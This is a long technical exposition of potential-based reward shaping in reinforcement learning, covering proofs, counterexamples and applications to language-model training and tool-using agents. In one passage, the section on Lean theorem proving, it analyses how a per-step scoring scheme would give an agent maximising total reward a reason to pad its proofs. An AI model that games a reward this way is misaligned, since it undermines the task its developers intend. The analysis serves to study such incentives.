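The theorem also has a shorter proof that doesn't need a reference state or a special reward for one route. This proof is unpublished, so readers will need to check the derivation themselves.

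For any dynamics T, if the original reward is R = −F/2, then R + F = F/2. A policy that is optimal under R + F maximizes the total F collected from every state, while a policy that is optimal under R minimizes it. If some policy is optimal under both, the highest and lowest possible totals of F must be equal in every state. All policies then have the same value under F from each state, so F is a trivial reward for these dynamics. Therefore, if F is not trivial under T, no policy is optimal under both R and R + F.

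In this construction, adding F to the original reward −F/2 gives F/2, the negative of the original. Shaping therefore reverses the whole policy ordering, so an agent that learns the shaped task perfectly does as badly as possible on the original one.

We still need to show that only potential shaping is trivial under every possible T. Suppose F is trivial under every such T. Two kinds of environment are enough to determine its form.

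1. Let every action in s leave the agent in s. Since all policies must have the same value, F(s, a, s) must be the same for every action a. Define Φ(s) = −F(s, a, s)/(1 − γ), so that staying in s forever is worth −Φ(s).
2. Pick another state s′ and any action a. Let a lead from s to s′, let every other action in s leave the agent there, and let the agent stay in s′ once it arrives. Staying in s forever is worth −Φ(s), and moving is worth F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). These must be equal, so F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

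The definition of Φ gives the same formula for a step from s to itself, since γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s) = F(s, a, s). So F is potential shaping on every step. If F is not potential shaping, then it is not trivial in at least one of these environments, and taking −F/2 as the reward there proves the theorem.

In the running example, the shaping reward F gives 9 for entering m and subtracts nothing for leaving. Staying at s earns no shaping reward, while moving to m and staying there earns 9, so F is not trivial. Suppose the original reward is −F/2. Entering m then gives −4.5, so the best policy is to stay at s. Adding F raises the reward for entering m to 4.5, which makes moving to m the best policy.

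This proof also gives a quick way to recover a potential from a table of shaping rewards, because the shaping reward for standing still in a state determines that state's potential. In the correctly shaped version of the example, the shaping reward for standing still at m is −1, so Φ(m) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A designer can compute every potential this way and then check the table's other entries against γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

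### How the published proofs use trivial rewards

Jenner and colleagues also use trivial rewards as an intermediate step, but they start from R = 0 instead of −F/2. Every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. If adding F preserves the set of optimal policies for every R, it does so for R = 0, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone, which means F is trivial.

The choice R = 0 does not by itself prove the theorem's stronger statement. Every policy is optimal under R = 0, including any that is optimal under R + F, so a designer would lose some optimal policies but never end up with a suboptimal one. The choice R = −F has the opposite weakness, because R + F is then zero and every policy is optimal after shaping. Any reward −cF with c strictly between 0 and 1 avoids both problems, including the midpoint, −F/2.

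Jenner and colleagues show that a trivial F is potential shaping by comparing infinite paths. They take two paths from the same state and choose dynamics that let the agent follow either one with certainty. Since F is trivial, both paths have the same return. The two paths may use the same action in the same state to reach different places, which no deterministic environment allows. In that case, they switch one of the steps to a different action. This leaves the return unchanged because they have already proved that a safe F can't depend on the action. All paths from a state therefore have the same return, which makes F potential shaping.

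*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two reward functions give returns that differ by the same constant k on every path from state s exactly when one is a potential shaping of the other with Φ(s) = −k. Setting the first reward to zero gives the last step of Jenner and colleagues' proof.

The argument with −F/2 also works when T is known and fixed. In a single environment, F is safe for every original reward exactly when it is trivial in that environment. A trivial F changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. If F is not trivial, adding it to the original reward −F/2 changes which policies are optimal. Requiring F to be safe under all dynamics rules out rewards that are trivial in some environments but not in others.

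### Which assumptions would not help

The two proofs show that several kinds of partial knowledge give a designer no extra freedom. Knowing that the real environment is deterministic doesn't help, because every environment in the proofs is deterministic too. Knowing that the original rewards are never negative doesn't help either, because adding a large enough constant to R makes all its values positive without changing the optimal policies before or after shaping. It also isn't enough to know that the original rewards are small, since −cF still leads to a complete reversal when c is tiny.

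The proofs depend on being able to connect any two states. The environment built from D has a direct step from s to z, but on a real road no rider can jump from the start to the goal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* call the 1999 result a partial converse because it assumes complete dynamics, meaning that any action may lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues prove that ruling out some transitions gives a designer no more choice of added reward in many cases, including ones where the agent can move only to neighbouring states, provided that whenever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them.

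## In what sense is this the only safe family of transformations?

People often state the 1999 result more strongly than its proof allows. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes potential shaping as the "only class of reward transformations that exhibits policy invariance" when the dynamics are unknown. Taken literally, this is false, because doubling every reward also preserves optimal policies, as Ng and colleagues noted.

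Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies under all dynamics and still differ by more than potential shaping and positive scaling. Another loose version of the claim wrongly rules this out, and the mistake is harder to spot.

In the theorem, the designer commits to F before knowing R or T. Fixing one or both of those beforehand changes the answer, so there are four questions about which F leaves the optimal-policy set unchanged:

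| | F must be safe for every T | F must be safe for one known T |
|---|---|---|
| **For every R** | Only potential shaping | Potential shaping and successor redistribution |
| **For one known R** | Potential shaping, scaling and some further changes | Any optimality-preserving transformation |

The previous section proved the theorem in the top left entry. Successor redistribution, in the top right, moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward the same. On the muddy road, where going ahead works with probability 0.8, a designer could add 1 for each success and subtract 4 for each failure. The expected change is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so this is safe for every R as long as the probability of success stays at 0.8. An optimality-preserving transformation, in the bottom right, is any change that keeps the set of optimal policies the same for the given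 T and γ, such as the bonus of 3 on the one-way road.

The bottom left entry applies to someone with one particular reward function who wants to know which changes to it are safe under all dynamics. Changing a single reward function R to R′ always amounts to adding F = R′ − R, so this row includes scaling.

In the top row, preserving the optimal policies is equivalent to preserving the whole policy ordering. Jenner and colleagues prove that if F preserves the optimal policies for every R, it also preserves the ordering. With R fixed, the two requirements differ, and each needs its own counterexample.

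### Where scaling fits

A rule that replaces every reward R with cR + F, where the number c and the function F are fixed, is safe for every R and every T exactly when c is positive and F is potential shaping.

For positive c, the reward cR + F has the same optimal policies as R + F/c, because dividing a reward by a positive constant does not change its optimal policies. By the theorem, F/c must be potential shaping, so F is too, with a potential c times as large.

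A small environment shows that c must be positive. Let all actions in state s leave the agent in s, and let R give M for action a and 0 for any other action b. The new reward is then cM + F(s, a, s) for a and F(s, b, s) for b. If c is negative and M is large enough, a is the only best action under R but is worse than b under the new reward. If c is zero, the new reward is F regardless of R, so it can't preserve the best actions for both M = 1, where a is the only best action, and M = −1, where a is the only action that isn't best.

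*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines two rewards as equivalent if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. It shows that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for all dynamics and starting distributions, but it doesn't assert the converse.

Scaling a reward can change the optimal policy when a second reward is added to it. If the first reward gives 3 for option A and the second gives 4 for option B, then B is optimal, but doubling the first reward makes A optimal, by 6 to 4. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a person whose reward θ depends only on the state and stays the same across tasks, while each task adds its own reward R. Two candidates for θ lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant. This fits the theorem, because the difference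 between the candidates has to be safe for every R and so must be potential shaping. A reward that depends only on the current state can be potential shaping only if the potential is constant.

### Two rewards with the same optimal policies everywhere

For the claim about pairs, we can build a counterexample with just two states (1 and 2), two actions (a and b), and γ = 0.9.

- R pays 1 for action a in state 1, wherever it leads, and 0 for everything else.
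- R′ pays the same, and also pays 0.05 for action b in state 1.

R and R′ have the same optimal policies under every T. To prove this, we first show that state 1 is always worth more than state 2. Under either reward function, V\*(1) is at least 1, because the agent can take action a immediately and no reward is negative. Every action in state 2 has zero reward, so V\*(2) is at most 0.9 times the larger of V\*(1) and V\*(2). If V\*(2) were at least as large as V\*(1), it would be a positive number that is at most 0.9 times itself, which is impossible.

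The best action in state 2 is therefore the one more likely to lead to state 1, and the two actions tie if they are equally likely to lead there. These probabilities depend only on T, so the optimal actions in state 2 are the same for R and R′.

In state 1, suppose b were optimal under R′. The next state is worth at most V\*(1), so

V\*(1) ≤ 0.05 + 0.9 V\*(1),

which gives V\*(1) ≤ 0.5. But taking a pays 1 at once. So b is never optimal, not even tied, and a is strictly best. With 0 in place of 0.05, the same argument works for R.

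No combination of potential shaping and scaling turns R into R′. If one did, R′(s, a, s′) would equal cR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Both rewards are always 0 in state 2, so staying there requires 0.9Φ(2) − Φ(2) = 0, which gives Φ(2) = 0. Moving from state 2 to state 1 requires 0.9Φ(1) − Φ(2) = 0, so Φ(1) = 0 too. That leaves R′ = cR, which is impossible because R is 0 for b in state 1 and R′ is 0.05.

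Any payment for b below 1 − γ = 0.1 works as well as 0.05, including a penalty of any size. This limit is exact. Suppose b keeps the agent in state 1, while a leads to state 2 and the agent can never return. With a payment of 0.1, always taking b is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as taking a. The limit on the bonus approaches zero as γ approaches 1, but a penalty for b is harmless at every discount factor.

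None of this contradicts the theorem, because adding a reward of 0.05 for b would change the optimal policy for other original rewards, such as one that gives only 0.025 for a. In the counterexample, R gives 1 for a, and no T can overcome that margin.

The pair R and R′ is also a counterexample to a broader reading of "only transformation". Skalse and colleagues use "transformation" broadly enough to include a map that turns R into R′ and leaves every other reward function unchanged. This map is safe for every reward and every T, but it is not a combination of shaping and scaling. The result about cR + F therefore depends on the transformation treating all rewards alike.

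R and R′ rank some suboptimal policies differently. Suppose both actions lead from state 1 to state 2, and in state 2, a leads back to state 1 while b stays. Two policies both take b in state 1, but in state 2 one takes a and the other takes b. Starting from state 1, both earn 0 under R. Under R′, the policy that returns to state 1 earns 0.05/(1 − 0.81), about 0.26, and the other earns 0.05.

### Two rewards with the same policy ordering everywhere

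One might hope that the claim becomes true if the whole ordering has to match. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, contains an example that shows otherwise. Two rewards, R₁ and R₂, pay only for action a₁ in state s₁, and the payment depends on where the action leads:

| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ in s₁, staying in s₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
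| a₁ in s₁, moving to s₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| any other step | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that a₁ keeps the agent in s₁ with probability p and otherwise leads to s₂. Each use of a₁ in s₁ then gives an average reward of 0.5 + 0.5p under R₁ and 1 − 0.5p under R₂. A policy's value is this average reward times the expected discounted number of times it takes a₁ in s₁. That number depends on the policy and on T, but not on the reward function. Both averages are positive for every p, so R₁ and R₂ both rank policies by this number.

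So in any single environment, switching from R₁ to R₂ multiplies values by a positive factor, but that factor depends on the environment. It is 2 if a₁ always leads to s₂ and 0.5 if a₁ always stays, so no single c works for both. Adding a potential can't account for the difference, because the zero rewards in s₂ again force Φ to be 0 in both states.

### Comparing lotteries instead of policies

Skalse and Abate make the claim true by requiring the two rewards to agree on more than which policies are optimal. For every starting state, both rewards must give the same ranking, by expected return, of all probability distributions over the trajectories (complete infinite paths of states and actions) from that state. Two rewards meet this requirement exactly when they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling.

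Shaping and scaling preserve optimal policies because shaping shifts all returns from s equally and scaling multiplies them by c. The proof that no other transformation does so under every possible dynamics uses a standard method from utility theory, which measures how good an outcome is by finding an equally good lottery.

1. Among the trajectories from s, some trajectory has the highest return under R₁ and some trajectory has the lowest. (Both exist because trajectories with a long common beginning have almost the same return.)
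2. For any other trajectory, there is a probability q such that a lottery giving the best trajectory with probability q, and the worst otherwise, has the same expected return under R₁ as that trajectory.
3. The rankings match, so the lottery and the trajectory must also tie under R₂. The trajectory's return under R₂ is therefore the same mixture, with the same q, of the returns that R₂ gives to those two extreme trajectories.
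4. It follows that G₂ = cG₁ + k for all trajectories from s, where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. The factor c is positive because the best trajectory beats the worst under both rewards.

(If all trajectories from s tie under R₁, they tie under R₂ as well, and c can be 1.)

The constant k can depend on the starting state, but the factor c must be the same for every starting state. A trajectory from s can go to any other state s′ in its first step, so the returns from s′ are part of the returns from s and must be scaled by the same c. R₂ − cR₁ then has return k(s) on every trajectory from s, so it is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −k(s).

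This stricter test distinguishes Skalse and Abate's two rewards. Suppose the agent takes a₁ once in s₁ and never again. If that step keeps it in s₁, the return is 1 under R₁ and 0.5 under R₂. If the step leads to s₂, the return is 0.5 under R₁ and 1 under R₂, so the two rewards rank these trajectories in opposite orders.

### Choices that no agent faces

Those two trajectories begin with the same action in the same state and differ only in where it leads, which T determines, not the agent. Revealing which trajectory is better would require a choice between two environments, one in which a₁ keeps the agent in the same state and one in which it moves the agent to another. An agent choosing between policies acts within a single environment, so its behaviour can't reveal a preference between the two trajectories.

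Under Markov dynamics, an action also has the same transition probabilities every time the agent visits a given state. If a₁ keeps the agent in s₁ with probability p, then a trajectory on which a₁ keeps it there the first time and leads to s₂ the second time has probability at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. A distribution that puts all its weight on this trajectory is a valid lottery, but no combination of policy and dynamics produces it.

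This restriction matters to behaviour, as one can see by lifting it. Suppose the agent starts in s₂, both actions there lead to s₁, and the environment remembers which one the agent took first. If it took a₁, then from now on a₁ always keeps it in s₁. If it took a₂, then from now on a₁ always leads from s₁ to s₂, and every action in s₂ leads straight back. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes a₁ whenever it is in s₁ earns the following:

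| First action in s₂ | Return under R₁ | Return under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 9.00 | 4.50 |
| a₂ | 2.37 | 4.74 |

The best first action is a₁ under R₁ and a₂ under R₂. An MDP with only these two states can't behave this way, because its next state depends only on the current state and action. So R₁ and R₂ are interchangeable only if the two states include everything that affects what happens next. A hidden variable in the environment can make the best action under R₁ differ from the best action under R₂.

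### Rewards that depend only on the state

The original claim about pairs is true for rewards that depend only on the state the agent arrives in, not on where it came from or which action it took. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two such rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

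The proof first rescales each reward function so that it assigns 0 to its worst state and 1 to its best. If the two rescaled functions have the same best and worst states, but assign different rewards to some state s, say 0.3 and 0.6, the proof picks a number in between, such as 0.45. It then builds an environment in which, from every state, one action leads to s, while the other leads to the best state with probability 0.45 and to the worst state otherwise. This gamble has an expected reward of 0.45, so it is better than s under the first function and worse under the second, and the optimal policies differ. If the two functions have different best or worst states, a choice between two states, each reached with certainty, is enough to make the optimal policies differ.

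This is the same lottery as in Skalse and Abate's proof, but here an agent can face it, because the reward is attached to a state and an environment designer can make any action lead to that state. By contrast, an agent can get a reward for taking a₁ in s₁ only by taking that action there.

The kind of reward also matters in the reverse problem, where two transition functions are equivalent if they give the same optimal actions for every reward. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) defines this equivalence separately for rewards on states, on state–action pairs and on whole transitions.

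### How many exceptions are there?

Skalse and Abate do not settle which pairs of rewards have the same policy ordering under every T, and the question still appears to be open. A fairly short, unpublished argument suggests that the exceptions are all closely related to their example, but readers should check it for themselves. The argument assumes that there are at least two states and two actions, and that policies are ranked by expected return from a random starting state, with every state possible.

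Suppose R₁ and R₂ rank policies the same way under every T. Then in each environment there is a positive c such that every policy's value under R₂ is c times its value under R₁, plus a constant. If the same c works in every environment, R₂ − cR₁ is trivial under every T, so it must be potential shaping, as the previous section showed. An exception therefore requires c to vary with T.

Changing T for a single action a in a single state s doesn't affect the values of policies that never take a in s. If two of these policies have different values under R₁, the gap between them determines c, so c can't have changed. So c can vary only if, for some s and a, all the policies that avoid a in s have the same value under R₁. This equality is an algebraic equation in the transition probabilities, so it holds either for every T or for almost none. If it holds for almost none, c is the same for almost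 every T and, by continuity, the same c works for every T. If it holds for every T, then R₁ is potential shaping on all steps except those that take a in s, and so is R₂.

Subtracting the shaping leaves two rewards that are nonzero only for one action in one state, as in Skalse and Abate's example. The average reward for that action must have the same sign under both for every T. If what remains of R₁ is positive for some next states and negative for others, what remains of R₂ must be a positive multiple of it. The only exceptions are pairs in which neither reward changes sign and both are zero for the same next states.

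It also follows that rewards that depend only on the state and action are never exceptions for the ordering. Removing the shaping leaves each of these rewards with one number, and two numbers with the same sign differ by a positive factor. The table shows when agreement under every T implies that two rewards differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

| Reward depends on | Same optimal policies under every T | Same policy ordering under every T |
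|---|---|---|
| State only | yes | yes |
| State and action | no | yes |
| State, action and next state | no | no |

No comparably short description is available for pairs of reward functions that share only their optimal policies. In the example with the reward of 0.05, no dynamics can make one of the actions worth taking, so its reward can take any value below a threshold without changing the optimal policies. With more states and actions, each threshold depends on γ and on many of the other rewards, so changing one reward can move the thresholds for the rest.

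## What more can be changed when the dynamics are fixed?

A designer who knows the dynamics T can change the reward function in far more ways without affecting which policies are optimal than one who must allow for every possible T. In an environment with ten states and four actions, a reward function has 400 entries. A change that preserves optimal policies under all dynamics has only 10 free numbers, compared with 370 when T is known.

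### Moving reward between outcomes

An agent chooses its action but not where the action leads, so only the action's average reward affects its choice. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by successor redistribution under T if, for every state s and action a,

Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′).

Here are two such rewards for going ahead from halfway on the muddy road:

| Outcome | Probability | Original reward | Redistributed reward |
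|---|---|---|---|
| reaches the goal | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| stays at halfway | 0.2 | −1 | 19 |
| average | | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Under the redistributed reward, the rider receives almost four times as much for getting stuck as for arriving. The rider still has no reason to act differently, because no action makes getting stuck more likely without also changing the average.

The reward enters the Bellman equation only as an average over next states, so redistributing reward among next states without changing that average leaves every V^π and Q^π unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other change to the reward leaves Q^π unchanged for a given policy π. This is because Q^π determines each action's average reward, which equals Q^π(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), but not the rewards for individual next states.

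The rewards on individual rides do change. A rider who gets through the mud on the first attempt now collects 5 instead of 10, and the standard deviation of the reward for that step rises from 4.4 to 5.6. A learner may therefore need more experience to estimate the same average.

A transition with probability zero has no weight in the average, so its reward can take any value. No action on the three-place road leads directly from the start to the goal, so a designer could attach a reward or penalty of a million to that jump without affecting behaviour.

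### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for fixed T and γ, two rewards give the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by a combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. They ranked policies by expected return from a random starting state and assumed the agent can reach every state.

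It is already clear that these three changes preserve the ordering. The converse takes four steps.

1. For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Its expected return is the sum of d(s, a) times the average reward of a in s, so the return is a linear function of the numbers d.
2. Consider the policies that take every action with positive probability. Each has its own d, since π(a | s) is d(s, a) divided by the total for state s. Skalse and Abate show that these d's fill a solid region of a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
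3. Within that region, the policies that tie under R₁ form parallel flat slices. If R₂ has the same ordering, it has the same slices in the same order. Returns under R₂ must then be c times the returns under R₁ plus a constant, for some positive c. (If all policies tie under R₁, they also tie under R₂, and c can be 1.)
4. The difference F = R₂ − cR₁ therefore gives every policy the same expected return. Take a policy that tries every action, and let V(s) be its value under F. If some action in s were worth more or less than V(s), always taking it there would change the return. So every action in s is worth exactly V(s). With Φ = −V, the average of F for each s and a equals the average of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which means that F is potential shaping plus successor redistribution.

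Skalse and Abate finish by counting dimensions, while step 4 above is more direct. It also shows that the trivial rewards for a given T are exactly the combinations of potential shaping and successor redistribution. The distribution of starting states makes no difference, because none of the three changes depends on it.

### Counting the free dimensions

With ten states and four actions, a reward function has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries, which divide as follows:

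| Part of the reward | Calculation | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | one potential per state | 10 |
| Successor redistribution | 40 state–action pairs, each with 10 entries and one fixed average | 40 × 9 = 360 |
| What remains | 400 − 370 | 30 |

We can add the first two numbers only if no nonzero shaping term is also a redistribution. A term that was both would average zero for every action, so Φ(s) would equal γ times an average of Φ(s′). That is impossible in the state where Φ is furthest from zero, unless Φ is zero everywhere.

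The remaining 30 dimensions describe how the actions compare, with three independent comparisons among the four actions in each state. One way to isolate them is to fix a policy π and replace the reward with the advantage Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that two rewards yield the same advantages exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. In each state the four advantages average to zero under π, so any three of them determine the fourth. Positive scaling multiplies all 30 numbers by the same factor.

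Redistribution has 360 free dimensions for every T, but the changes it allows depend on T. If every action has a certain outcome, nine of the ten entries for each state and action belong to impossible transitions, and changes to these entries make up all 360 dimensions. If every next state is possible, increasing one entry requires decreasing another for the same state and action. A redistribution designed for one T generally changes the averages under another, so only the 10 dimensions of shaping preserve optimal policies under all dynamics. Redistribution also accounts for a larger share of the entries as the number of states grows, reaching 99.9% with 1,000 states.

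Many designers use rewards that depend only on the state and action. Such a reward has only 40 entries, with nothing to redistribute between next states. Potential shaping alone would usually make it depend on the next state, because it adds γΦ(s′), and only a constant potential avoids this. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer can still use other potentials by combining shaping with redistribution. The designer adds γ times the average of Φ(s′), minus Φ(s), which depends only on s and a. This again gives 10 free dimensions and leaves 30, but the designer now needs to know T to calculate the average.

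### Keeping only the best policies

A designer who cares only about the optimal policies can change more. Skalse and colleagues call R′ an optimality-preserving transformation of R, for given T and γ, if some function ψ that assigns a number to each state satisfies

Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R.

The left side is the value of taking action a if the next state is worth ψ(s′). The inequality means that no action is worth more than ψ(s). Every state has at least one optimal action, for which equality holds, so ψ(s) is the value of the best action. This means ψ solves the Bellman optimality equation for R′. That equation has only one solution, so ψ is the optimal value function for R′.

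Because equality holds for exactly the actions that were optimal under R, all of those actions remain optimal, including ties, and the strict inequality for the other actions prevents them from becoming optimal. Conversely, if R and R′ have the same optimal policies, the condition holds with the optimal values of R′ as ψ, so the definition covers every reward change that preserves the optimal policies.

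A designer can test a proposed R′ by calculating ψ from the old optimal actions and then checking the other actions. An example is the bonus of 3 for the step from start to halfway on the three-place road, with γ = 0.99. Going ahead was optimal at both start and halfway, so equality requires ψ(halfway) = 10 and ψ(start) = 11.9. The bonus fails on the two-way road because turning back from halfway to start is worth −1 + 0.99 × 11.9 = 10.78, which exceeds 10. It passes on the one-way road.

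A designer can also construct a reward by choosing any ψ, setting the average reward of each optimal action so that equality holds, and making the average reward of every other action lower by any positive amount. With ten states, four actions and one optimal action per state, the designer chooses 10 values of ψ and 30 shortfalls, which together determine the 40 average rewards. Adding the 360 dimensions of redistribution gives 400, the number of entries in the reward. Knowing the optimal policy therefore limits the reward but does not determine the value of any combination of its entries.

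The same results show how much an observer with unlimited data, who knows T and γ, could learn about a reward in this environment:

| What the observer knows exactly | Changes the observer cannot detect | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Q^π for a known policy | successor redistribution | 360 |
| Maximum causal entropy policy, with known β | redistribution and shaping | 370 |
| Policy ordering | redistribution, shaping and scaling | 371 |
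| Optimal-policy set, with no ties | optimality-preserving transformations | 400 |

The count of 371 assumes that the reward is not trivial. There are infinitely many policy orderings but only finitely many optimal-policy sets. With four actions, each state has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible sets of optimal actions, so grouping rewards by their optimal policies gives 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, groups in this ten-state environment.

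### A reward that only encodes the old policy

The simplest choice is ψ = 0 in every state. The condition then requires the average reward to be zero for each optimal action and negative for every other action. For instance, R′ can be 0 for optimal actions and −1 for all others.

On the three-place road, going ahead would earn 0 and turning back −1, with no special reward for reaching the goal. The optimal policy is the same as before, but writing this reward down requires solving the task first. The reward records only which actions are optimal, so every original reward with the same optimal actions produces the same one. An agent trained on it under new dynamics would repeat the old actions regardless of where they now lead.

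Even on the original road, the 0/−1 reward ranks imperfect riders differently. Suppose one rider turns back at the start half the time and never at halfway, while another turns back at halfway 40% of the time and never at the start.

| Rider | Value of the start, original reward | Value of the start, 0/−1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| turns back at the start half the time | 7.82 | −0.99 |
| turns back at halfway 40% of the time | 7.47 | −0.65 |

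The first rider makes more mistakes, but each does about half as much harm, since turning back at halfway also undoes the step already made. The 0/−1 reward penalizes all mistakes equally, so it reverses the ranking. This matters when training stops before reaching the optimum.

### Text generation

In most applications nobody knows T precisely, but text generation is an exception. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as an agent whose state is the prompt plus the text so far. Each action appends one token, a word or piece of a word, to produce the next state. This transition rule is deterministic and the same for every model.

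Successor redistribution therefore changes only the rewards of impossible transitions, such as adding the token "cat" and getting a text that ends in "dog", which no model ever receives. For rewards that a model can receive, only shaping and scaling preserve the whole policy ordering, even though T is fully known.

Shaping still allows many changes to a token-level reward. Developers usually don't discount within a response, so γ = 1 and the shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of zero for finished texts. Each text has only one possible history, so the states form a tree. Two token-level rewards then differ by shaping exactly when, for each prompt, their totals differ by the same constant on every complete response. To see why this condition is sufficient, let F be the difference between the rewards, and suppose every complete response to a prompt has the same total F. All ways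 of finishing a partial text s share the path up to s, so they must have the same total F from s onward. If Φ(s) is minus that remaining total, F is the shaping term for Φ.

For example, suppose a response is A or B followed by C or D, and only AC is correct and scores 1. Let the potential of an unfinished text be the average score of its completions, which is 0.25 for the prompt, 0.5 after A and 0 after B.

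| Response | Original score | Shaped reward, first token | Shaped reward, second token | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| AD | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| BC | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| BD | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The model now gets feedback on its first token, and every total is lower by 0.25. There are six token rewards and three potentials, which leaves three dimensions, the differences among the four response scores.

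So a designer may spread credit over the tokens in any way that keeps these differences in total reward. A penalty of 0.01 per token changes them, because it lowers the totals of long responses more. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes using a model of response length as the potential instead. This rewards tokens that bring the response closer to its end, without making short responses better overall. The guarantee requires the potential to stay fixed while the policy trains.

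Potential shaping also explains a reward hidden in the trained models themselves. Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising it for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version. Let λ be the strength of the penalty, π\* the optimal policy for this combined objective, and V\* its value function. Rafailov and colleagues show that

λ log [ π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s).

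Anyone with both models can calculate the left side, which is the original token reward r shaped with the potential V\*. Over a complete response, it adds up to the original total reward minus the value of the prompt. That value cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so comparing them can't distinguish r from the shaped version. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same kind of log-ratio to recover token rewards from a model trained on demonstrations.

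Some rewards for individual steps look like shaping but fail the test of totals. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained language models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Adding a proof step (a tactic) is again pure concatenation, and Lean's feedback affects only the reward. Every tactic in a successful proof scored 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05 and the rest scored −0.1.

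A six-tactic proof would total 6 under these scores and a three-tactic proof only 3, so an agent maximising the total would have a reason to pad its proofs. A tactic's score also depends on what comes later, so the same tactic after the same beginning can score 1 in one proof and −0.05 in another. Kim and Yun show that a potential can reproduce the scores along any single proof, but this is true of any list of numbers. Shaping requires one potential that works for all proofs, and Kim and Yun explicitly claim no guarantee of optimality.

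Their training method doesn't add up the tactic scores over a proof, which removes the direct incentive to pad it. With 64 attempts per problem, one model trained this way solved 59.2% of the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 57.9% when trained on final outcomes alone. Both versions solved 19% of the ProofNet benchmark.

### Agents that use tools

A model that searches the web or runs code does not control everything that enters its text. *Turn-PPO* (2025) notes that each step within a response adds one token, but between responses the environment adds a whole block of text. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts mathematical reasoning, where transitions are deterministic and known, with agents' environments, where they are random and unknown.

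When transitions are random, a designer can redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. If a tool call works 90% of the time, for example, adding 1 for each success and subtracting 9 for each failure averages zero. But if the success rate falls to 80%, the average becomes 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and the agent has a reason to avoid the tool. Few designers know such rates exactly, and any update to the tool can change them. So although more changes are harmless for these agents than for a plain text generator, designers have little basis for choosing them, and potential shaping remains the safe option. *HarnessMDP* (2026) applies potential shaping to software that controls a fixed language model, whose replies determine the transitions. However, its experiments used a potential of zero and rewarded only the final result.

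Multi-turn tasks can also be deterministic, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes in its model. In that case, redistribution again changes rewards only for impossible transitions.

Where replies are random, the hidden reward changes its meaning. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that the log-ratio becomes

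λ log [ π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)] − V\*(s),

where E is the average over possible replies. The values no longer cancel along a path, because the value of the state that the agent actually reaches can differ from the average. Suppose an agent can only make one tool call, which works half the time, and receives 1 if it works and 0 otherwise. The agent has no choice, so the trained and reference models behave identically and the log-ratio is 0 in both cases. The original reward distinguishes the lucky run from the unlucky one, but the log-ratio does not.

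The log-ratio gives the advantage of each action under the penalised objective. This is the original reward after shaping with V\* and a successor redistribution, so it ranks all policies as the original reward does, as long as the tools and users respond as they did in training. Oh and colleagues used it to score agents' steps, for example to choose the best of eight attempts at a task. Across five benchmarks and four model families, it outperformed both scores based on the model's confidence and specially trained reward models. The exact formula assumes a perfectly optimised policy, so it is an approximation for real models.

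Potentials can also be useful in training without a guarantee that optimal policies are preserved. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potential of a situation as the average return of the attempts that passed through it. In one household task, heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, this gives credit for opening the right cabinet even in an attempt that later fails. The method then divides the differences in potential by their standard deviation among attempts in the same situation. This divisor varies between situations, so the terms no longer cancel along a path, and the paper presents the result as a training signal, not as policy-preserving shaping.

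## How many different dynamics does it take to remove the extra freedom?

If a reward depends only on the state and action, an observer can usually recover it up to a constant by watching the same maximum causal entropy agent in two environments whose dynamics are known. If the reward also depends on the next state, the observer needs many more environments, and no number of them removes the ambiguity from potential shaping.

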